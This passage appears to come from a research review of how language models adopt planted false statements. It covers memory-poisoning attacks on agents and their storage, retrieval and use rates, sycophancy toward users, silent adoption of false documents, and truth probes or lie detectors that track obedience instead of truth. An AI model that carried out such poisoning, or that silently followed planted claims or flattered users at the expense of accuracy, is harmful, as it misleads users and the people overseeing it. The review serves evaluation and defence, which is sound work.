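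Choosing false answers at random can produce absurd statements. Jeripity Venkata swapped answers at random within each category, and one of the resulting sentences named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 60 of the false sentences when given them without any earlier answer. Most of the 60 concerned facts the model had learned, but a minority were impossible in this way. Researchers who don't check for such cases may mistake a model's ability to detect nonsense for confidence in a fact it has learned.

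The effect of prior knowledge depends on whether the model has already answered. The table shows how often each model followed a false sentence about the least-known and best-known thirds of the subjects, ranked by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | False sentence alone: obscure | False sentence alone: well known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
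| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

(The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known subjects as 94.6%, but this is its rate for obscure ones.)

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a model follows the false sentence change with the subject's popularity. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views multiplies the odds by e^β, where β lies between −0.38 and −0.50 depending on the model, so the odds fall by 31% to 40%. At the smaller effect, a model that followed a false sentence 80% of the time would follow it about 73% of the time for a subject one unit more popular.

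Page views are only a proxy for what a model knows. With no text supplied, the five models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of the false sentences displaced a wrong answer or a guess. When a single message restated Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The differences for the other models were small. To test whether a planted statement overrides knowledge, a study needs an eligibility filter that keeps only questions the model answers correctly beforehand.

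The wording of the question can matter more than the fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the false claim preceded an ordinary question. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. A high adoption rate from one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model generally adopts false claims.

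### Repetition and apparent source

Repeating a false statement can make a model more likely to adopt it, even though repetition adds no evidence. In the same study, Pythia models of every size followed the claim 85% to 97% of the time when it appeared twice. The 2.8B model followed a single copy only 29% of the time. This is a concern for memory stores because an agent may save several versions of one planted entry and later retrieve them together.

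The effect of separate supporting passages is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave question-answering systems up to 100 retrieved passages and swapped the answer in all of them. The memorization ratio was 14.1% for a system trained and tested with one passage, 3.6% for one trained and tested with 100, and 1.5% for one trained with 100 but tested with one. The low ratios are better explained by training with 100 passages, which usually contained the answer, than by the number of passages read in the test. Jeripity Venkata instead takes the drop from 14.1% to 3.6% as evidence that a large volume of text overwhelms a model's own knowledge.

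The apparent source of a statement matters too, at least when two statements conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests this with invented data, so that parametric knowledge cannot affect the answers, and presents the data in tables to reduce the influence of writing style. Models consistently chose information from sources that seemed more credible, even when they could decline to answer, but repeating a less credible source's information could reverse this. Instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent the reversal. Additional training worked better when combined with a prompt about credibility.

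In Kwon's access-control tests, most models treated a claim from a user much like one from a forged "system of record". The agent in those tests had only one account of Alice's clearance, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding above. A source label may help a model choose between two entries but have little effect when there is only one.

The effect of formal or confident wording is less well understood. According to Jeripity Venkata's review of earlier research, models are more likely to follow assertive statements in controlled tests, but assertiveness has almost no correlation with how much they use real documents. A formal style therefore may not make a planted memory more persuasive in an actual product. An unusual style may also make the planted text easier to detect.

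### Competing true evidence

A single supporting passage can make a model much more likely to keep its original answer. Xie and colleagues gave models different mixtures of passages supporting and contradicting their original answers. With two contradicting passages and no supporting ones, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. Adding one supporting passage to the two contradicting ones raised the rates to 30.0% and 50.3%. With two supporting passages and one contradicting passage, the rates were 86.2% and 91.0%.

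The order of the passages affected some models as much as their content did. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting passage did. GPT-4's rate hardly changed.

The length of the contradicting passage also mattered. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were complete, but only 18.8% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer. Cutting down the supporting passage made almost no difference. Memory entries are usually short, so a model might be less likely to adopt a planted one when a full document supports the answer it learned in training. These results come from 2023 models, so they need repeating on current ones.

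A single document can also contain competing evidence. Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names, dates and numbers in their passages, leaving real details among the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of questions correctly from the original documents, 91.88% with 80% of the details replaced, and 92.30% with all of them replaced, so mixed documents were very slightly harder than wholly fictitious ones. Five of the other six models also did better with all the details replaced than with 80% replaced, by less than one percentage point each, but the researchers did not establish that these differences were more than chance.

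An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the document, whether or not the document is true. When the models answered reasoning questions about the fully fictitious documents incorrectly, they gave the real-world fact in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. For four models, the rate was about as low when the documents kept the familiar names and changed only dates and quantities. Familiar material evidently makes documents easier to reason about, but few of the errors come from reciting a remembered answer.

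The benchmark instructs models to use only the document, so a high score shows that a model can work with altered facts but doesn't show that it would accept them without that instruction. The benchmark is still a useful control, because if a model cannot use an invented passage correctly, its failure to follow a false passage about a real subject may be due to poor comprehension rather than resistance to the false claim.

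### When the model cannot know better

Results are harder to interpret when the planted statement concerns a private fact. If an assistant's only record of how many playlists a user has is a planted entry giving the number as 15, the assistant can repeat the number, decline to answer, or look for a way to check it.

Let p be the probability that the entry is correct, b the benefit of a correct answer, and c the cost of a wrong one. If declining has a value of zero, repeating the entry is worthwhile when

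p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

A wrong playlist count does little harm, so the assistant should repeat the entry even if its memory is only moderately reliable. Because a planted entry looks the same as a genuine one, an assistant that refused to use such entries would also lose the benefit of its real memories. Even 100% adoption could therefore be reasonable here, although it would also show how much damage someone could do by successfully planting an entry.

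The objection is that p should depend on where the entry came from. A user is normally a better authority on their own life than a web page that the assistant happened to summarise. The difference matters most when mistakes are most harmful. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should act only when p is at least 90%. It might reasonably put the probability at 95% for bank details that the user typed and 60% for details from a web page. It should then use the user's details and check those from the web page, even though it has no independent knowledge of either. *Whose Facts Win?* found that models prefer credible sources, which suggests that they can make such distinctions, although the study did not test private facts in an assistant's memory.

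This is a strong objection to how many memory systems work, but it counts against the model's judgement only if the model can see the source. If consolidation has left only the sentence "The user has 15 playlists", the system has failed, but the model may have responded as well as possible given its input. If the entry is clearly labelled with its source and the model ignores the label, the error is the model's. Kwon's "unverified" label reduced wrong grants of access without eliminating them, so both kinds of failure probably occur.

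An experiment can test how a model uses provenance labels by giving the same false private entry different labels and including true entries with each label. If the model adopts the false entry equally often whether the label names the user or an unknown web page, it is not using the label. If it rejects everything from web pages, including the true entries, it is using the label but losing useful memories. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the assistant does with the information. Rejecting all web entries would not be worthwhile for playlists but probably would be for bank details.

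## What counts as adopting a false statement

Researchers use at least five criteria to decide whether a model has adopted a planted statement. The table applies each one to the entry "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for a model that answers Canberra in the clean run. It lists the criteria roughly from weakest to strongest evidence that the model treats the entry as true.

| Criterion | What the model does in the altered run | What else could explain it |
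|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Says Sydney, Melbourne or "I'm not sure" | The entry may have confused the model without persuading it |
| The answer matches the planted statement | Says Sydney | The model may be repeating its notes |
| The model acts on the statement | Books a flight to Sydney for a user who wants to visit the national parliament | The model may be doing what it thinks the user's notes require |
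| The model reasons from the statement | Says that Australia's capital is on the coast | The model may be using the entry as a premise for this task only |
| The model holds to the statement under challenge | Still says Sydney after the user replies "Are you sure?" | The model may defend whatever it said last |

The choice of criterion can change a result considerably. In the GRACE benchmark, most of the correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B lost after reading a wrong context became refusals to commit to an answer. Counting every changed answer as adoption would therefore give a figure at least four times as high as counting only answers that match the false statement.

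Actions are useful evidence because they can contradict what a model says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that when a chat model makes two contradictory statements, there is no obvious way to tell which one it believes. If an assistant says that Australia's capital is Sydney but books a flight to Canberra when asked for one to the capital, the booking is probably the better guide to what it believes. Actions also matter more than statements for harm. A user who ends up in the wrong city is no better off if the assistant would have admitted the mistake when challenged, so a security researcher might reasonably care more about the booking than about that admission.

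Questions about the consequences of the false statement are harder to answer by copying the entry. The entry doesn't mention the coast, so a model that answers that the capital is on the coast has combined the entry with information it already had about Sydney.

Some evidence suggests that defending a statement is a stricter test of adoption than reasoning from it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures and tested them on false claims that those figures would have believed. Across two training methods and two models, the trained versions reasoned from the claims more often than they defended them. For one version of Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 34.5% for reasoning from the claims and 14.2% for defending them.

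A defence rate should be compared with the rate for true statements, though, because models sometimes abandon true statements too. The same version of Llama defended true claims from the figure's own time in only 64.9% of cases when the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how the user words the challenge. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what a user's reply does, such as disagreeing, from any answer it contains. In tests on fairly small open models, asking again almost never corrected a wrong answer, while stating the correct answer often did. One group consisted of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already kept when the question was repeated once. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the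 phrasing. Models also abandoned many correct answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one.

These were ordinary mistakes, and the models may not have known the right answers, so a bare "I think that's wrong" might work better against a planted statement about Australia's capital. But a model that switches to Canberra when the user names it may just be copying the user. A researcher could check by naming Melbourne instead. If the model switches to Melbourne as readily, its switch to Canberra is weak evidence that it knew the right answer.

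### Other reasons for giving the planted answer

A model can answer "Sydney" without treating the entry as true, because "Sydney" is the correct response if the prompt tells it to answer from the user's notes. Running the test again without the instruction would show whether the answer depended on it. Instructions can have a large effect, as Jeripity Venkata found when telling models to use their own knowledge.

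A model may also report what a document says without being told to. A passage followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, so the answer "Sydney" may mean only "the passage says Sydney". Asking separately what the notes say and what the capital actually is would distinguish reporting the statement from adopting it.

The model may be role-playing if the surrounding text sets up a character or an imaginary world. The researcher can check by asking it to step out of the role and answer again. The model may also agree with a claim only because the user seems to believe it. The researcher can test this by attributing the claim to someone else or by telling the model that the user won't see the answer.

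### Silent and flagged adoption

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that follow a false document tell the user that it contradicts their own knowledge. The study drew 150 questions about psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A language model judged that 142 of them had a wrong option that could support a believable false document. Of those, 86 were eligible because every tested model answered them correctly at least 80% of the time. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

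For each question, a language model wrote an account supporting the wrong option, from a prompt that didn't reveal whether the option was right. Another step turned the account into documents at three levels of formality: a LinkedIn-style post, an encyclopedia-style article and an academic paper. In one example, a man with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the false documents support draining the space around his lungs.

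The researchers first ran a multiple-choice test with the encyclopedia-style articles and with false passages from two older benchmarks. Each model read a passage and a question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an option. The models mostly chose the planted answer, except on the FaithEval benchmark, whose false claims are more blatant. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. This figure is for the multiple-choice test alone and does not cover all three levels of formality.

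Luo and colleagues call it "silent adoption" when a model follows the document without noting a conflict, and "flagged adoption" when it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. In the Sydney example, a flagged adoption might read "Australia's capital is normally given as Canberra, but these notes say Sydney, so the answer is Sydney." Silent adoption was the more common failure, and flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. All five models were more likely to keep their original answer when they flagged the conflict.

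Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentioned the conflict but its answer did not. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification meant for the user, while Claude did the reverse. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so users would not know that the model had detected a problem. A silent-adoption rate based only on visible answers therefore combines cases where the model missed the conflict with cases where it detected the conflict but left it out of the answer.

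Luo and colleagues regard flagged adoption as a failure to resolve a conflict the model has recognised. This is open to question, because the prompt gave a passage and a question but did not specify whether to answer from the passage or from general knowledge. If a model treated the task as a reading exercise, pointing out the conflict and then giving the passage's answer would be reasonable. The criticism is fairer if the user clearly wanted the true answer.

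The researchers then used the 86 questions and all three levels of formality in more realistic tasks. A user might ask for help with personal study notes on chest injuries or, in the high-stakes version, with an emergency department's treatment protocol. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored whether each response completed the task, flagged the conflict and corrected the false claim.

Completing the task was a poor measure of adoption. GPT-5.4 complied more often than Sonnet 5, but when it complied it also corrected the false claim more often than any other model, so a count of completed tasks would overstate how readily GPT-5.4 adopted false claims. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, and when it did comply it was less likely to flag the conflict. Refusals were not clear-cut either, because in some of the 74 that the researchers read, the model had corrected the text and drafted a revised version.

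The document's formality mainly affected Sonnet 5, which complied less as the documents became more formal. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less when the stakes were high. The plausibility of the claim had a more consistent effect. On the high-stakes tasks, nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% did when they were most plausible, which is also when a user is least likely to catch the false claim.

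The five tested models gave the plausibility scores, which no human experts checked. The models sometimes rated a document as fully plausible but raised a conflict when asked to use it, so asking a model whether a claim is believable can't replace giving it a task. They also occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, so they may have flagged some false documents for reasons other than recognising the planted claim.

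### Pleasing the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how much of this behaviour depends on the user. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. They kept the claim the same but varied its supposed source.

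The models followed a claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party. But they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They were also more likely to follow a source that the prompt described as more often right in the past. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

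To test whether models were trying to win the user's approval, the researchers also varied who would see the answer. The prompt said either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood the difference.

This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to a particular audience. It doesn't rule out the possibility that training made them agree automatically, since they would then do so regardless of the audience. Both prompts also stated that the score depended only on factual correctness, which might have reduced any attempt to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

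Shapira and colleagues conclude that deferring to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to new text. In one comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted answers from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. For half of these questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. System prompts warning against sycophancy also made models less responsive to both users and credible sources.

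The researchers looked for a shared cause inside two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ, which measures how unlikely the model finds a given response, by approximately

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

They averaged this quantity over 512 sycophantic responses from each model. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and, of the rest, set the 1,000 with the highest averages to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible. The altered models deferred less to users and did about as well as before on standard tests, but they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when those sources were right.

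When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using claims from reliable sources instead of users, about a third matched the original selection. When they repeated the original selection with different sycophantic examples, 70% to 85% matched. Sycophancy and ordinary updating thus seem to share some mechanisms, but not all. A model with a low adoption rate in a planted-memory experiment may therefore also ignore good corrections.

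### Role-play and truth probes

Some researchers look inside the model to find out whether it regards its own words as true. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using these numbers. In its usual form, it computes

s = σ(v · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, and v is a list of weights that the probe learns from statements known to be true or false. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researcher then applies the trained probe to new statements, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with the planted entry in the context.

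Sturgeon and colleagues used such probes on models playing 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference in probe results between the two groups would reflect the character's beliefs.

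When given a system prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character in every test, but the probe scores changed much less. The character's beliefs scored higher relative to the false statements the character would have rejected, but they did not move into the range of true statements. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in the character's voice gave a similar result, raising the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

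Open Character Training, a more intensive method that also trains the model to describe itself as the character, raised the probe scores by 0.124. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time, up from 14.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. The probe and the behavioural tests therefore broadly agree on which training method leads to deeper adoption. For individual statements, however, the probe score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the statement.

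When the user challenged a claim, the fine-tuned models often withdrew it while staying in character. This suggests that a model can speak in Darwin's voice without being committed to his beliefs.

### What a probe may be tracking

True statements usually differ from false ones in other ways. For example, they are more likely to appear in ordinary text, and an honest assistant is supposed to produce them. A probe may learn one of these differences instead of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) took eight probes from earlier work and tested them on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

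In the basic test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. A second test removed this cue by placing both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. A third tested whether the probe tracked truth or obedience to the prompt. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", above a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

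The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the probability that the probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same kinds of statement in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
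| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had just lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| A new mix that includes orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The new probe, built by von Klinski and colleagues, did far better, as expected, because its training data was designed to separate truth from obedience. Other confounds probably remain. With a different model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed this test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 when all the answers followed the same character prompt.

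These results are a problem for using probes on planted memories. An entry naming Sydney as the capital makes the answer "Sydney" more likely, and may also make "Sydney" the answer the model predicts the user wants. A probe that tracks either of these would indicate that the model now represents the claim as true, whether or not it does.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. This casts more doubt on the shift they found after Open Character Training than on the tiny shift after ordinary fine-tuning, because speaking as Darwin should also make Darwin's beliefs more likely and raise the scores. But a probe that worked poorly with a character prompt could miss a real change. Their probe ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in chat format, though that check used ordinary statements without a character.

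What a probe measures can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using general questions. They included examples from an "opposite day" game, in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose, so that the probe would not simply learn to predict what the model was about to say. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The probe's scores for questions on that subject reversed, while those for basic science stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. They think the model may be taking on a role suggested by the conversation, in which case the probe measures what is true for that role.

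Some shifts are even harder to interpret as belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that text with no bearing on a statement's truth often changes the probe's output. An experimenter therefore needs to know how much a harmless memory entry would move the score before attributing a change to the false entry.

Tran trained a probe on first answers from Qwen2.5-7B and kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. Its scores rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so they seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on. The pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models, so it may be limited to a few. In the same conversations, the model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it assigned to its answers often rose. Researchers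 who treat a single measure of confidence as belief could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they choose.

### Belief depth

Because no single test is reliable, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) combined several in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They assess it by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it maintains the fact under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

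One of their false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). To test generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run. To test robustness, they told the model to answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

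The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using several methods, then applied these tests. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts arguing for the false fact as convincingly as possible, and used the best one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true.

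| Measure | Prompting | Training on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The model mostly used the false fact | The model mostly used the false fact |
| Robustness | Belief fell substantially under challenge | Belief mostly held, except for some of the least plausible facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Scored most false facts as true and the originals as false | Scored most false facts as true and the originals as false |
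| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Told the false facts from true ones | Missed the most plausible ones |

The plausibility of the fact mattered with both methods. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The claim that Sydney is Australia's capital is also obviously false to most models, so even training might not implant it deeply.

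Prompting is the closer comparison for planted memories, because a retrieved entry is also text in the context. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the robustness tests that prompting does not change a model's underlying beliefs. But the tests may be somewhat unfair to prompting. A prompted fact has only the prompt to support it, so a model that gives it up after a good counterargument may be revising its view sensibly. Giving up the fact is good evidence that the model believed it only weakly, but weaker evidence that the model thought it was false all along.

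The evidence from activations is also mixed. The ordinary probe classified most prompted falsehoods as true, so the claim that the model represents them differently from genuine knowledge depends on the stricter probe. That probe tested for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, and Slocum and colleagues point out that such a difference need not mean disbelief. In the trained models, for example, the probe may have responded to the synthetic documents' frequent use of words expressing surprise.

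Sturgeon and colleagues found that character prompts hardly affect what a model represents as true. Their prompts described a person, whereas the prompts tested with the ordinary probe contained long arguments that a specific claim was true. The ordinary probe's different result on prompting therefore doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. A planted memory normally states a claim in a sentence or two without supporting arguments, so neither result carries over directly.

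### Can a prompt change what a model believes?

Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the model does. They argue that a new context may change a model's beliefs, so it can be a mistake to assume, as experimenters often do, that a model believes the same thing in two contexts. Experimenters who assume this conclude that the model is lying or playing along if it says something different in the second context.

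Their main example is a system prompt telling Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept identifying as Qwen under normal questioning and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's training. They compared this with prompts from an honesty benchmark called MASK, one of which casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. There, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always led the model to identify as Gemini again.

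Smith and colleagues argue that Gemini was not just obeying its system prompt, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did assigning it a far-fetched or fictional identity. They also found that the models they asked judged the Qwen prompts much more plausible than the MASK ones, and they take this as a sign that a model is more likely to believe a prompt it finds plausible.

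The example may not extend to well-established facts. A model has little independent evidence about which company made it, and the system prompt is a normal place to find out, but it has read about Canberra in countless documents. Slocum and colleagues found that models give up prompted facts when challenged. This is compatible with Gemini's persistence because the two studies tested claims for which the models had very different amounts of contrary evidence.

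The disagreement affects how researchers should label a false answer. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying as contradicting what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, so a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round is lying. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model believes it. If Smith and colleagues are right, some answers that fit this definition could be honest, because the prompt has changed what the model believes.

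In a planted-memory experiment, the clean run shows the model's answer without the entry. Assuming that the model still believes that answer when the entry is present is a further step. The assumption is fairly safe for Canberra, especially if the model mentions Canberra in its reasoning or returns to it after a bare challenge. It is much less reasonable for private facts such as the playlist count, because there is no hidden knowledge for a probe or a challenge to uncover.

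## Measuring storage, retrieval and use

An attempt to plant a false statement can fail at storage, retrieval or use, but a single success rate doesn't distinguish between them. If a researcher tries to plant the false entry naming Sydney as Australia's capital and the assistant still answers Canberra, the model may have read the entry and resisted it, or the entry may never have been stored or retrieved.

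Pulipaka and colleagues therefore give each attempt three indicators, each worth 1 or 0. The storage indicator is 1 if the memory now contains the planted statement in meaning, even if the wording differs. "Australia is governed from its capital, Sydney" would count, but "The user asked about Sydney" would not. The retrieval indicator is 1 if the system returns that entry for a later request, and the use indicator is 1 if the answer or action then reflects the statement. An attempt succeeds from end to end only if all three are 1, so

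P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | stored and retrieved),

where the vertical bar means "given". The table applies this to three invented assistants.

| Invented assistant | Stored | Retrieved, of those stored | Used, of those retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| B | 7.5% | 70% | 80% | 4% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 6% | 4% |

In 1,000 attempts, assistant A stores 950 planted statements, retrieves 665 of them and uses 532. Assistant B stores only 75 and uses 42. Assistant C has the same end-to-end rate as B because it rarely follows planted statements, though it often retrieves them. B follows the statements it retrieves as often as A does, and is safer only because it seldom stores them. If another program could write to B's memory directly, B would be about as vulnerable as A.

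### Conditional rates and mismatched samples

The multiplication works only if each rate is calculated as a share of the attempts that passed the previous stage. If a researcher divided every count for assistant A by the original 1,000 attempts, the rates would be 95%, 66.5% and 53.2%. Multiplying these gives 34% instead of 53%, because each later rate includes the earlier failures again.

In published work, the abbreviation AUR refers to two rates with different denominators. Pulipaka and colleagues use it for "adversarial usage rate", the share of retrieved memories that affected the model's behaviour. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, use it for "attack utilization rate", the share of all attempts that succeeded from end to end.

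Conditional rates can also mislead when they come from different samples. Suppose half of the planted statements are plausible and half are absurd. The system stores all the plausible statements and none of the absurd ones, and it always retrieves what it has stored. In a separate test, with every statement placed in its context, the model uses 90% of the plausible statements and 10% of the absurd ones. The storage and use rates are both 50%, and multiplying them gives an end-to-end rate of 25%. The true rate is 45%, because only the plausible statements are stored and the model uses 90% of those.

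In general, if S and U are the storage and use indicators for a statement and retrieval never fails,

average of (S × U) = (average of S) × (average of U) + covariance of S and U.

The covariance here is 0.20, which is positive because the same statements tend to succeed at both stages. If whatever helps a statement at one stage hurts it at another, the covariance is negative, and multiplying the separate rates overstates the danger.

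Zang and colleagues found a conflict of this kind between storage and retrieval when they tested four existing attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases. Rewording the planted text to resemble likely future requests was supposed to help retrieval, but it reduced the share that the systems stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. When the researchers put the original text straight into the store, the retriever returned it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% when the memory systems processed the text first. Some of this drop may come from cases in which the system wrote nothing, but a retrieval rate measured on entries written directly into the store is not a safe substitute for one measured on what the system saves.

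The results for their own method show how confusing separately defined rates can be. Averaged over 12 combinations of agent and memory system, storage succeeded in 76.1% of attempts, retrieval in 94.2% and the whole attack in 73.4%. Multiplying the storage and retrieval rates gives 71.7%, which would seem to be the highest possible rate for the whole attack, even if the agents used everything they retrieved. The actual rate is higher because their retrieval rate counts any memory derived from the planted text, including memories that had lost the false claim. The agents evidently retrieved and used about 96% of the claims that survived storage.

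### Stage rates for six assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tested storage with 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details (the "behaviour" set). In the other 200, it concerned how an agent should carry out tasks (the "agent action" set).

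They tested retrieval and use with 400 of the false memories, 200 from each set, in new conversations that no longer contained the document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns, and the agent tests were simulated tasks in OpenClaw. The table gives the agent-action results for models that saved memories with their own tool.

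| Model | Stored | Retrieved for a related request | Used if in context, related request | Used if in context, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

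The paper's abstract defines its headline range of 60–89% as how often retrieved memories led agents to act as the attacker intended, but the introduction defines it as how often the system retrieved the memories. The table shows that the abstract is right, since retrieval was 94% to 98%. The range applies only to related requests. Across both related and unrelated requests, the agents used the planted memory in 45.5% of 1,200 tests.

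A model can be strong at one stage and weak at another. GPT-5.4 stored 99.4% of the behaviour memories but used them only 42% of the time when they were in its context during a related conversation. Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and used them 69% of the time in those conditions. These usage rates include cases where the memory had only a slight influence, because a judge model rated each conversation from 1 to 4 and any rating above 1 counted as use. Across all the behaviour conversations, GPT-5.4 showed some influence in 21% and strong influence in 16%.

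The retrieval rates in the table come from a small language model that read the stored memories and picked out the relevant ones. The researchers also tried the more common method, a search that returns a fixed number of entries closest in meaning to the request. For agent tasks unrelated to the planted memory, the language model picked that memory 13% to 19% of the time, while the search returned it at least 98% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues think the search returned it so often because requests to agents resemble planted memories about agent work, even when their subjects differ.

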